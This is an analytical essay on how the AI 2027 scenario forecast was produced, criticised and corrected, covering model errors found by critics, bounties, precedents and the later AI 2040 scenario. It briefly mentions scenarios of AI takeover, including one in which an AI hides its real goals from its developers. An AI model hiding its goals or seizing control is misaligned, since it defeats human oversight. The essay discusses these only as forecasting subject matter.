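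Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Larsen used to work, wrote about this problem in *Burdensome Details*. He discussed the Poland experiment and warned about futurists who produce plausible and very detailed future histories. He thought that learning to spot the error in a direct comparison was only "slapping a band-aid" on the problem.

Lifland told AXRP that one attraction of writing a scenario was that it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Whether that feeling helps depends on what the reader believed before. Someone who had dismissed a fast takeoff because they had never pictured one may end up with a better estimate, like the forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland, but a reader who already took it seriously may become too confident. The experiments can't show which kind of reader is more common.

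### The charge of false certainty

Sun summarised several objections to the form in the introduction to her jasmi.news interview with Kokotajlo. Some critics argued that AI 2027 hides how much power people have over the outcome and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Another critic thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy, because their authors always frame them to suit their own goals. The LessWrong user titotal argued that, given the errors in the team's model, the scenario created a dangerous illusion of certainty.

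The complaint about power is half right. The ending depends on a human decision, so the scenario doesn't present doom as inevitable, but a committee of ten people makes that decision and almost everybody else can only react. Sun doubted many of the predictions but defended the form, because authors who attach dates to their claims can be shown to be wrong in public. This is a good reason to publish a dated scenario, but it doesn't help a reader in 2025 decide how much of it to believe before the dates arrive.

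When Sun asked Kokotajlo whether the format creates an illusion of certainty, he said he worried about that. He said the team presents the story as one path through a branching tree, and that most readers seem to understand this. He gave no evidence that they do, and the team later added its note about 2027 to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". He mainly wanted more people to write more scenarios, because he thought readers who could see many possible futures wouldn't mistake one for the only one. The team was working on two more branches at the time and had held a contest for outside writers, which drew about 15 entries. He said most were of very low quality. In one entry, life continues as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope leads to global governance.

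More alternative scenarios would help, but Kokotajlo also encouraged people to accept most of AI 2027 and write a new continuation from the point where they disagree. Scenarios written this way would share the same beginning. Readers could find a dozen different endings and conclude that everyone agrees about the first two years, when the writers had only reused them to save work. People who expect little change from AI also have less reason to write a scenario, and theirs would be duller to read. Few alternatives will have Alexander to rewrite them or Lightcone to design their websites, so people are likely to keep remembering the original.

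An exercise that Kokotajlo described in the same interview avoids most of these problems. Each participant had three hours to write a scenario. The organisers then printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest, and people walked along it as they would in a gallery. Everyone had the same time and the same paper, so no scenario looked more likely because of better design. The scenarios aren't public because the participants wrote them under a confidentiality rule.

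The team could also have put the odds next to the story as a count out of 100 possible futures, since people reason better about counts. In FutureSearch's forecast, a superhuman coder arrives by 2027 in roughly 10 of them. Alexander called the story an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies that things move at least this quickly in about 20, but he wrote that on his blog, not next to the story.

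## Errors found after publication, and the rewards for finding them

When AI Futures Project launched AI 2027, it offered $100 for each error people found. It offered at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast so much that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. A high-quality alternative scenario would earn $2,500, and people who disagreed about a forecast could bet against the team. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a computational physicist who posts as titotal, soon found serious faults in the timelines model. Fixing them moved one of the model's medians by more than two years, but the team did not change the scenario.

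### Bets and alternative scenarios

A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project reported that it was reviewing many proposed bets and had confirmed two. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AIs would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo had good reason to take the bet, since his median for AGI, a later milestone, was 2028. But Lifland's published median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so by his forecast the team was more likely to lose.

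Most of the other offers to bet were essentially about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team asked instead for bets on what else would happen if there was one. These would have tested more of the scenario, since its political predictions could be wrong even if its date was right.

Like Kokotajlo, Lifland was disappointed by the roughly 15 alternative scenarios people submitted. He told AXRP that little good work had built on AI 2027 given how much attention it got. The small prize may be part of the reason. Kokotajlo's 2021 post took him about a month of full-time work, and $2,500 is low pay for someone who could write one as good. The team named three scenarios that would have met its standard, *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, but all three predate the prize.

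The team replied in public to one alternative scenario, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team said it had left these shocks out of its own story because each was less likely than not, although at least one would probably happen. If, for example, the three shocks were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, and the chance of all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. This is a fair objection to Yitzi's scenario, but it also counts against AI 2027, because the chance of none of the three would be only 34 per cent.

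### A start of 15 nanoseconds

Johnson found the first major fault within weeks of publication. Lifland and Jurkovic had given a 40 to 45 per cent probability to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Johnson noticed that the starting point barely matters on this curve, and said that even an absurdly weak system would lead to AGI within a few years. He then reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

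That is 60 billion times shorter, and making up the difference takes about 36 extra doublings. With Lifland's central values, and before counting any help from AI with the research, the wait for a horizon of ten working years changes like this:

| Growth of the time horizon | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 45 months |
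| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 235 months |

The far lower start delays the forecast date by eight months on the accelerating curve and by more than 13 years on the ordinary one. When Johnson ran the full simulation, which mixes the two kinds of curve, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" but rejected the comparison with the sloth, because a sloth has none of the general skills that the project's argument for acceleration relies on. This is a fair defence of using the curve for the AIs of 2025. But Lifland and Jurkovic disagree more than 80-fold about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the same curve puts their two horizons only eight months apart.

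Lifland revised the model in May 2025. In an appendix to his supplement with Jurkovic, he thanked Johnson for suggesting or inspiring every change. The most important one took better account of diminishing returns (each improvement in AI software takes more research than the last) and moved the time-horizon median 13 months later. Lifland also cut from 45 to 25 per cent the chance that the horizon is already accelerating, and made acceleration more likely as the horizon grows. That added five months. Finally, he replaced the fixed 10 per cent with a range.

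| Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, median | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Time-horizon model, most likely year | 2026 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, median | December 2028 | March 2030 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, most likely year | 2027 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

### Why that curve?

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist, published a critique of the timelines model that was almost as long as the supplement. titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, partly through a YouTube video with millions of views. titotal read the simulation's roughly 300 lines of code and redrew its curves. Lifland checked the draft for factual errors before it came out. Most of the critique concerned the April version, because the team didn't put its May changes on the website until 8 June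 and didn't announce them. Lifland later apologised for this.

Like Johnson, titotal objected to the accelerating curve. The formula gives a meaningless complex number for any date after the horizon becomes infinite. A curve this strange needs good reasons, and titotal thought the authors' reasons were weak.

In one of these errors, Lifland and Jurkovic got the direction of an effect backwards. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make acceleration more likely. They cited a rumour that OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months after the main stage of training, whereas xAI released Grok 3 after one. But if two models come out 24 months apart, and their makers held the first for seven months and the second for one, the makers finished training them 30 months apart. Recent progress was therefore slower than the release dates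 suggest. The authors conceded this and, in December 2025, marked the argument as mistaken in the supplement.

The authors kept their main argument, that the longest tasks demand few new skills. In reply, titotal calculated that their curve goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. A person on a much longer project can spend years studying along the way, but an AI would need new training, and a company can't add much computing power or data in five weeks. The authors agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible. Both sides relied on intuition, since nobody has tested an AI on a thousand-year task.

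### Running the model backwards

A model of progress should roughly reproduce the past when run backwards. When titotal tried this, the model put the speed of algorithmic progress at about 0.6 times its 2024 level in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025, an increase of more than 80 per cent. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. The authors replied that the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable, but that they hadn't looked deeply into the objection and probably wouldn't, because it mostly concerned the old version.

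There was in fact a bug. Let m₀ be the speed of algorithmic progress today, m₁ the speed once there is a superhuman coder, and p the share of the way from one to the other. Lifland and Jurkovic had intended the speed to be

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^p

Here the 1 is the progress that humans would make alone, and only the part due to AI grows. The code instead used

m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^p

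so the human part grew as well. If m₀ is 1.1 and m₁ is 8.5, the speed halfway there should be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Going backwards, the intended formula settles at 1, while the one in the code keeps falling towards zero, which explains the odd result for 2022. Without knowing that the authors had meant something else, titotal had simply called the formula unjustified. A commenter under the authors' June reply suggested keeping the human part constant and letting only the AI part grow, which is what the authors had intended. They disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the median by about nine months.

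The model also fitted METR's measurements of past AIs poorly. METR had only 11 data points, which titotal thought was far too few for a model with nine or more adjustable numbers. To show how little can be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves, each of which fits if the reader accepts a plausible excuse for the points it misses. The dates below are when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

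| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
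| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The critic, titotal, endorsed none of these. The authors agreed that more checking against data would be good, but thought it wasn't feasible without leaving out factors that matter. They added that someone who accepted the rest of the model, but was sure the horizon wouldn't accelerate by itself, should still give superhuman coders more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. This is a good answer to anyone who calls 2027 impossible, but it doesn't address titotal's complaint that the data fit 2035 about as well.

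### The graph that didn't come from the model

AI 2027 includes a box explaining its forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027, with a graph of rising time horizons. Alexander shared a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that a new model's result was consistent with the curve, but that it was far too early to tell.

The timelines model had not produced this curve. The website's version showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, but the model used 10 per cent. After titotal had raised these problems for several weeks, Lifland plotted runs of the simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them. He and Kokotajlo apologised and promised to be more careful in future.

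This was probably the most misleading error for ordinary readers. Few people would ever open the code, but anyone could check on the graph whether new AIs were keeping up with the curve. Even if they were, that didn't support the model, because the curve was only a rough sketch.

The authors responded in different ways to the smaller objections:

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The "exponential" case accelerates too, because AI speeds up the research | Conceded, and clarified in December 2025 |
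| The simulation ignores the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores and uses dates the forecasters chose | Defended the use of judgement, but agreed to explain it better |
| The RE-Bench stage serves no purpose | Agreed that dropping it might be better, since it dated from before METR's time-horizon data |
| The highest possible RE-Bench score is a guess | Disputed, because fitting the curve without a guess gives a maximum of 0.5, and known solutions score 1.0 |

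In the critique, titotal wrongly accused the authors of leaving their chosen RE-Bench dates out of the write-up. A table in the supplement listed them, and titotal corrected the error and apologised. The authors announced a $500 award to titotal under the bounty programme, compared with the $2,500 they had offered for a good story.

### How far the forecasts moved

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that addressing everything Johnson and titotal had pointed out moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029, or 27 months. The May revision accounts for 18 of those months, and the other nine match the estimated size of the bug. Johnson therefore prompted about two-thirds of the change, though he is much less well known than titotal because, as Lifland told AXRP, he never wrote a big post about it.

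Another error, disclosed in December 2025, concerned how long it would take to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough. Lifland had estimated 6.9 months, but better reasoning would have given him between 0.7 and 1.9 years. Nearly all the large corrections made the forecast later. Honest mistakes should be about as likely to make a forecast too late as too early, so this pattern may mean that the authors checked less carefully when a result agreed with their story. It could also arise because people who think a forecast is too early mostly look for errors that made it too early.

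At the end of December the team replaced the whole model. The new one forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland's first median for this was 2032. He had expected the superhuman coder, which he considers a harder milestone, in 2030, so his forecast had moved back by more than two years. Some journalists then reported Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's, because the model's front page displayed Lifland's. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. About three months after releasing the new model, it moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

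The team never changed the story. The updated models of May 2025 still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and the most likely year had hardly changed. The date had also come from Kokotajlo's judgement before the published model existed, so a critic could refute most of the model without giving the team much reason to rewrite the story.

The readers of the drafts had missed these faults, but publishing the code let Johnson expose one of them with a single absurd input. Having the code isn't always enough to find such faults, though. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had also tried the simulation and set the chance of acceleration to about zero because it looked suspicious, but who missed many of the problems that titotal described.

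The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both sides in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He wrote that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet, then listen and make the model less wrong. That approach worked here, but it worked less well for people who read the original forecasts in April and had no particular reason to come back for the corrections.

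### Whether the model was worth publishing

The critic titotal accepted rough models and science fiction but objected that the team had attached a rough model to a short story and promoted the result as rigorous research. A casual reader would see the graphs and assume that strong evidence lay behind them, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027. The critic recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

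Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of the specific faults, but basically none of the arguments against the value of the exercise. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes and a model together are better than vibes alone. Its authors had earlier called theirs the least bad timelines model available and challenged others to do better. They also pointed out that publishing the model let people see where the estimates came from and criticise them, as titotal had just done.

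Some commenters objected that the least bad model can still be worse than none. One cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s. It became much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. A politician's hunch about debt would have been easier to argue with than the paper. titotal's advice is also incomplete, because people choosing a plan that works in many futures need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is, and titotal gave no probability for AGI arriving soon.

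Much of this disagreement is about how clearly the guesses were labelled. Lifland's guesses are useful to someone who knows they are guesses, and the supplement gives his reasons for most of them. But he admitted that the supplement never prominently stated how much it relied on them. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer in case people outside his circle decided the forecast was useless, though he suspected he might be rationalising. Lifland and Jurkovic added one in December 2025, stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The team replaced the model the same month.

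## Which steps were new

Military planners, oil companies, climate researchers and novelists had between them already used versions of every step behind AI 2027, some as early as the 1950s. But war games, published models, a separate writer and rewards for finding errors seem to have been new to AI scenarios that give dates for events.

### Earlier dated AI scenarios

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to describe what an AI takeover would look like, because many people had said one might happen but he thought few had worked out the details. He found it "kind of crazy that no one else has done this." That view was reasonable in early 2024, when he wrote the first draft, but less so by publication, since two of the three scenarios that AI Futures Project considered good enough for its prize had come out in February 2025.

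The oldest of the three, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), is Samuel Hammond's series of essays about how AI could weaken governments, and it includes a dated timeline. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025) runs to 2040. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) has the plot most similar to AI 2027's. In it, an AI at a fictional company called OpenEye hides its real goals.

| | *What 2026 looks like* | *AI and Leviathan* | *A History of the Future* | *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | AI 2027 |
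|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Time spent | About 1 person-month | – | – | – | 30 to 60 person-months |
| Outside comments on drafts | Workshop participants | – | – | – | More than 100 people |
| Published models | None | None | None | None | Five supplements, some with models |
| War games | None known | None known | None known | None known | About 25 |
| Separate writer | No | No | No | No | Scott Alexander |
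| Rewards for errors | None known | None known | None known | None known | $100 each |

A dash means the answer isn't known. Bloggers often show drafts to friends without mentioning it, so the three scenarios with dashes may well have had outside readers. The authors also weren't working in isolation from one another, since Hammond is listed as a reviewer of AI 2027.

The row on models also needs a qualification. Researchers had published detailed models of AI progress before 2025, including Cotra's report on computing power and Davidson's model of takeoff, but they hadn't built a month-by-month story around them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is harder to classify. This long essay extends trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 is plausible, and Lifland places it in the same genre as AI 2027. If it counts as a dated scenario, AI 2027 was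 more thorough about showing its calculations but wasn't the first to show them.

### Thirty person-months or sixty

AI 2027 took at least 30 person-months, based on figures Kokotajlo gave jasmi.news, compared with about one for the 2021 post. He has also said that it took five people a full year, which would be 60 person-months. The lower figure is more plausible because it fits Lifland's account of who worked when.

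These estimates leave out the volunteers. If 25 war games had ten players each and lasted four hours, the players spent 1,000 hours on them, or about six person-months. If 100 readers each spent two hours on the December draft, they spent 200 hours in total, which is more than Kokotajlo needed to write his 2021 post.

Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written a post as accurate as his, but were too busy building AI at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic or trying to make it safe. If he is right, they lacked free time rather than knowledge, and the most useful thing he did was to found an organisation that pays people to write scenarios. This isn't a new forecasting method, but it made most of the other steps feasible, including the 25 war games, which one person working in the evenings couldn't have run.

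### The scenario-writing workshop

Around early 2024, Lifland helped run a workshop that built on the format of the 2021 vignettes workshop. In the first of three sessions, participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, they met in groups of three to review, discuss and revise what they had written. The third was for open discussion and more revision, and ended with a short period for feedback.

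The organisers added conditional forecasts to the older cycle of writing and criticism. Participants would read someone else's scenario up to a certain stage and ask, "If I saw all this happen, when would I expect superintelligence?" They asked similar questions about the chances of humans losing control and of a good future.

Suppose Ann expects superintelligence in 2035, and Ben's scenario has AIs running small companies by 2027. If seeing those companies would move Ann's estimate to 2029, the event is worth watching for. If it wouldn't change her estimate, she and Ben can stop arguing about it. AI 2027 didn't include estimates of how much such events would change someone's forecast. These would have helped readers decide how much to change their minds as each chapter came true or failed to.

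There is a little evidence that participants can do without these estimates. Dean helped run a modified version of the workshop for a student group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours of silent writing and small-group discussion. He and his co-organiser stopped asking how likely superintelligence and doom were by the end of each scenario, and thought this improved the workshop. They asked instead for predictions of AI scores on seven tests, and later decided that about three would have been enough. But this was one session with one group, and estimates that participants find tedious to make could still be useful to readers.

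Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the survey after the original workshop said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mainly because it made people do something they already wanted to do. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously.

The survey suggests that writing a scenario is useful even if nobody reads it, as Kokotajlo also says of his 2021 post. The survey doesn't show that the workshop made anyone's forecasts more accurate. To test that, the organisers would have had to collect predictions from participants and from similar people who hadn't attended, then wait several years to compare their accuracy.

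### Precedents outside AI

Herman Kahn helped make scenarios a standard tool of military planning at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote about how a nuclear crisis might develop one decision at a time, so that planners would notice where someone could still choose differently. The October 2027 vote in AI 2027 has the same purpose. RAND also ran political games in that decade, in which people played governments, so both writing forwards and war-gaming are about 70 years old.

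Shell's planners began using scenarios in the early 1970s. Under Pierre Wack, they warned managers about a possible jump in oil prices before the crisis of October 1973. Shell's planners normally present several futures and avoid calling any of them a forecast, because managers given a single forecast tend to stop preparing for anything else. AI Futures Project instead published one main story as its best guess, with a more hopeful branch. This makes AI 2027 easier to prove wrong, but less useful to anyone who needs a plan that works in several futures.

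Shell's scenarios also come with calculations. The Centre for Future Generations, which studied several older projects before writing its own AI scenarios, described Shell's 2025 set as quantitative models of the energy system presented through engaging stories. The Centre also drew on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers use to describe how the world's population, economy and politics might develop this century. Each pathway combines a story with detailed projections.

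Climate researchers went further than the AI 2027 team by having separate groups run the same pathways through different models, so readers can see how much a result depends on the choice of model. FutureSearch's forecast is the nearest equivalent in AI 2027, but its forecasters mostly put their own numbers into the team's framework. A group that built its own model might have noticed the faults that Johnson and titotal found later.

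*The Third World War* (1978) reads like a novel more often than any of these projects. General Sir John Hackett, a retired British commander, wrote it with other senior officers, a diplomat and an economic journalist, as a history of an imagined war between NATO and the Soviet Union in 1985. Like the AI 2027 team, they combined expert knowledge, exact dates and a plot. But Hackett also wanted NATO to spend more on conventional forces, so his book is partly an argument, which Kokotajlo says a scenario forecast shouldn't be. Hackett and his colleagues published a second version in 1982, whereas the AI 2027 team hasn't changed its story.

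P. W. Singer and August Cole's *Ghost Fleet* (2015) is a thriller about a war in which China and Russia attack the United States. It has hundreds of endnotes, which show that the weapons and technologies in the plot exist or are in development. The notes and boxes in AI 2027 partly serve the same purpose. Singer and Cole called their book fiction rather than prediction, though, so the endnotes only had to show that the technology was realistic. AI Futures Project had to show that its events were likely, which is harder because a footnote can prove that somebody has built a drone but not that a president will use it.

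The remaining steps also have precedents. For *AI 2041* (2021), the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories, and Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, followed them with technical essays. This is close to the arrangement with Alexander, except that the stories are separate and don't form a timeline. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades sent small cheques to readers who find errors in his books. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk.

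| Step | Earlier example | How new it was in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing forwards from the present | Kahn's scenarios, Kokotajlo's 2021 post | Old, but longer and repeated after a full practice scenario |
| War games | RAND in the 1950s, Intelligence Rising from 2018 | New to dated AI scenarios |
| Models published beside the story | Shell, climate pathways | New to dated AI scenarios, unless *Situational Awareness* counts |
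| Outside comments | The vignettes workshop | Old, on a much larger scale |
| A separate writer | *AI 2041* | New to dated AI scenarios |
| Rewards for errors | Knuth's cheques | New to dated AI scenarios |

The combination may have been new. Climate researchers had models and extensive review but no plot, while Hackett's book and *Ghost Fleet* had plots but no published models. It's hard to be sure, because military planners keep many of their scenarios secret. The team doesn't claim to have invented the approach. When it introduced its 2026 scenario, it cited the American military's war games about Taiwan and the scenarios that intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners use.

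### What the team changed for AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* came out on 9 July 2026. It has six authors, with Larsen listed first and Kokotajlo last. Two of them, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, hadn't co-written *AI 2027*, although Greenblatt had reviewed it. According to Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in an AI forecasting competition in 2025.

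The AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post for *AI 2040* that the scenario had taken most of the team's time for the past year. If the five authors other than Greenblatt each spent at least half of that year on it, the total is at least 30 person-months, about the same as the lower estimate for AI 2027. By this estimate, the team didn't find a way to write its second big scenario with less work, despite its practice.

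The biggest change was that the team recommends the deal between the United States and China, and predicts only its effects. Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, as a rule, America makes only good choices in the story and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. So the team couldn't just assume that China would agree to the deal, and spent a lot of time on whether it would.

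The team calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. In doing so, they may find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed or has unpleasant side effects. AI Futures Project thinks people rarely do this because it could expose problems with their favourite policies, and because doing it to a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain. The team had already learned something this way when it couldn't fit a long pause into AI 2027. But a writer who wants a policy to succeed also has a reason to invent a way around each obstacle, so the method works best when someone who dislikes the policy can object, as the team's paid critic did.

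The AI Futures Project team used slightly different sources for *AI 2040* than for *AI 2027*. The front page of *AI 2027* lists trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes. *AI 2040* lists conversations with experts at the leading American AI companies, experience at OpenAI, tabletop exercises, and discussions with policymakers and specialists in national security and AI policy. It doesn't mention trend extrapolation, though the team must still have used it to estimate the date of the default intelligence explosion and to write the supplement on computing power.

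The supplements grew most, from five in AI 2027 to 15 in *AI 2040*, not counting a page of common questions and a summary of the problems the plan is meant to solve. Takeoff, computing power and security each have one again. Most of the others are about policy, such as verifying the deal, finding secret AI projects, and how the deal might break down. One is about governing space. Lifland told AXRP before the launch that the main text would probably stay at a similar length while the boxes and supplements expanded. This keeps the story readable, but readers of AI 2027's drafts had already neglected the timelines supplement, and people seem unlikely to be more diligent with three times as many supplements.

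Alexander wrote less of *AI 2040* than of AI 2027, and the team didn't list him as a co-author. He called the difference one of degree, and said staying off the list also let him discuss the plan more freely. He now says he "did a lot of writing for AI 2027", which sounds less modest than his 2025 launch post but fits what Lifland told AXRP. In an earlier draft, he called the right speed of AI progress the "Golden Path", but "the more dignified team members" removed the phrase.

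The team also edited the scenario with policymakers in Washington in mind. Alexander wrote that they moved the question of how to auction galaxies out of the main text because it might put those readers off. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Kokotajlo said that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that the team would probably annoy many people with clumsy framing. These accounts are compatible, because a team can do its analysis first and then decide which parts to show policymakers. But readers of the main text won't see some of the team's strangest beliefs, and those beliefs might affect how much they trust the rest.

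The team again put a year in the title that it isn't firmly committed to. In the story, AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after people hand over some government powers to them in 2040. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until 2100. The choice of title is surprising, since readers had spent a year arguing about whether 2027 was a median or a mode. Its publicity value to the team probably outweighs the confusion it causes.

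The authors have been clearer about the odds in interviews. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. Taken at face value, those figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

The team still wants other people to write scenarios. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) argued in *Plan A* that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan for the intelligence explosion in nearly as much depth. He asked for many competing scenarios, both predictions and plans. These may take a while to appear, since the 2025 prize attracted few good ones. A plan also takes more work than a forecast, because its author has to defend the policy as well as the story.

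### Whether later projects publish their methods

The Centre for Future Generations has published a much fuller account of its method than the AI 2027 team has. Its researchers worked from August 2024 to April 2025, about the same time as the AI 2027 team, and got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027. They also joined a study group, founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, whose members met regularly to criticise one another's scenarios.

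The Centre's researchers started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, rather than writing forwards from the present. They reduced these to nine, including whether AIs can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of everyone else. They treated each factor as true or false, which gives 2^9, or 512, possible worlds. They then discarded the worlds that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

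For example, the researchers decided that an AI arms race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AIs had automated AI research. This judgement excluded 128 possible worlds, a quarter of the total. Someone who disagrees with it can see exactly which worlds it excluded, whereas the AI 2027 team has published no list of the events it considered and rejected.

Readers can also find mistakes. The Centre's list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year. A later passage defines it as at least one year, while explaining why a narrow lead can't normally coexist with a developer that is a year ahead of everyone. That explanation makes sense only under the list's definition. The mistake may not have affected the finished scenarios, but nobody outside the Centre could have spotted it if the researchers had published only their stories.

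The Centre doesn't claim that other projects can reuse its method. One disadvantage is that sorting worlds by nine yes-or-no questions shows which futures are possible but not how one event leads to the next, so the researchers still had to write the stories afterwards. They named Kokotajlo's 2021 post as one of their four main influences, alongside work from RAND, Shell and climate research, and said it helped them decide which near-term details to track.

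Other projects have copied the supplements more readily than the explanation of method, as Europe 2031 did with Dean's compute forecast. The AI 2027 team published three times as many supplements for *AI 2040* as for AI 2027, but again explained how it wrote the story with only a short list of sources.

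## What the process bought in attention, trust and accuracy

AI 2027 reached far more people than its authors expected, and some well-informed readers took it seriously while disagreeing with its dates. Neither fact shows that the forecast is good. So far, AI has moved in roughly the direction the story describes, but more slowly. Most of the predictions that can already be checked are extensions of trends, because the events that drew on the war games come later in the story.

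### How many people noticed

Within a few weeks of the launch, AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. They also reached audiences that probably overlap little, through the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, *Lawfare*, and the conservative host Glenn Beck. Someone added a dancing anime girl in front of the website's panel of numbers, and a bar in San Francisco played the result at a happy hour.

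Lifland told AXRP that the response to AI 2027 was perhaps at the 90th percentile of his expectations. The scenario's success surprised its authors, so it is weak evidence that the same method would reach a million readers again.

The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is Vice-President J. D. Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

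A critic on LessWrong took this answer as proof that AI 2027 had failed. He thought the thriller plot about an arms race had overshadowed the safety argument, possibly because of the rewriting. Someone replied that getting a vice-president to even consider a pause was an immensely positive result for a single piece of writing. Vance's answer is poor evidence for either view, since much of Washington was worried about losing to China long before AI 2027 came out.

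The published figures give little evidence of what drew the audience. If all 166,000 viewers of the Patel interview went on to the website, and none would have found it otherwise, the interview accounts for about a sixth of the visitors. The real share is probably smaller, though the viewer count may leave out people who only listened. The research probably brought in few readers directly, but it attracted people who write long replies, and those replies kept the scenario in the news.

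On jasmi.news, Sun suggested another reason for the attention AI 2027 received. As a journalist, she relies on people in the field to publish work that outsiders can follow, and she thinks few people who know what they are doing write that way. If she is right, Kokotajlo's knowledge and Alexander's prose were worth much more together than apart, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. For example, if removing any one of Alexander, Kokotajlo's reputation or the website would have halved the audience, giving each half the credit would add up to 150 per cent.

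AI 2027 could be compared with Joshua Clymer's scenario, which has a similar plot but was written by one person. The difference in readership would roughly show how much AI 2027's approach as a whole added, but not which part of it mattered.

The title probably helped too, but Lifland said that it led people to focus on the timelines more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. He still thinks many readers changed their minds in the right direction, towards believing that advanced AI could arrive quickly.

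### Who gave it weight, and why

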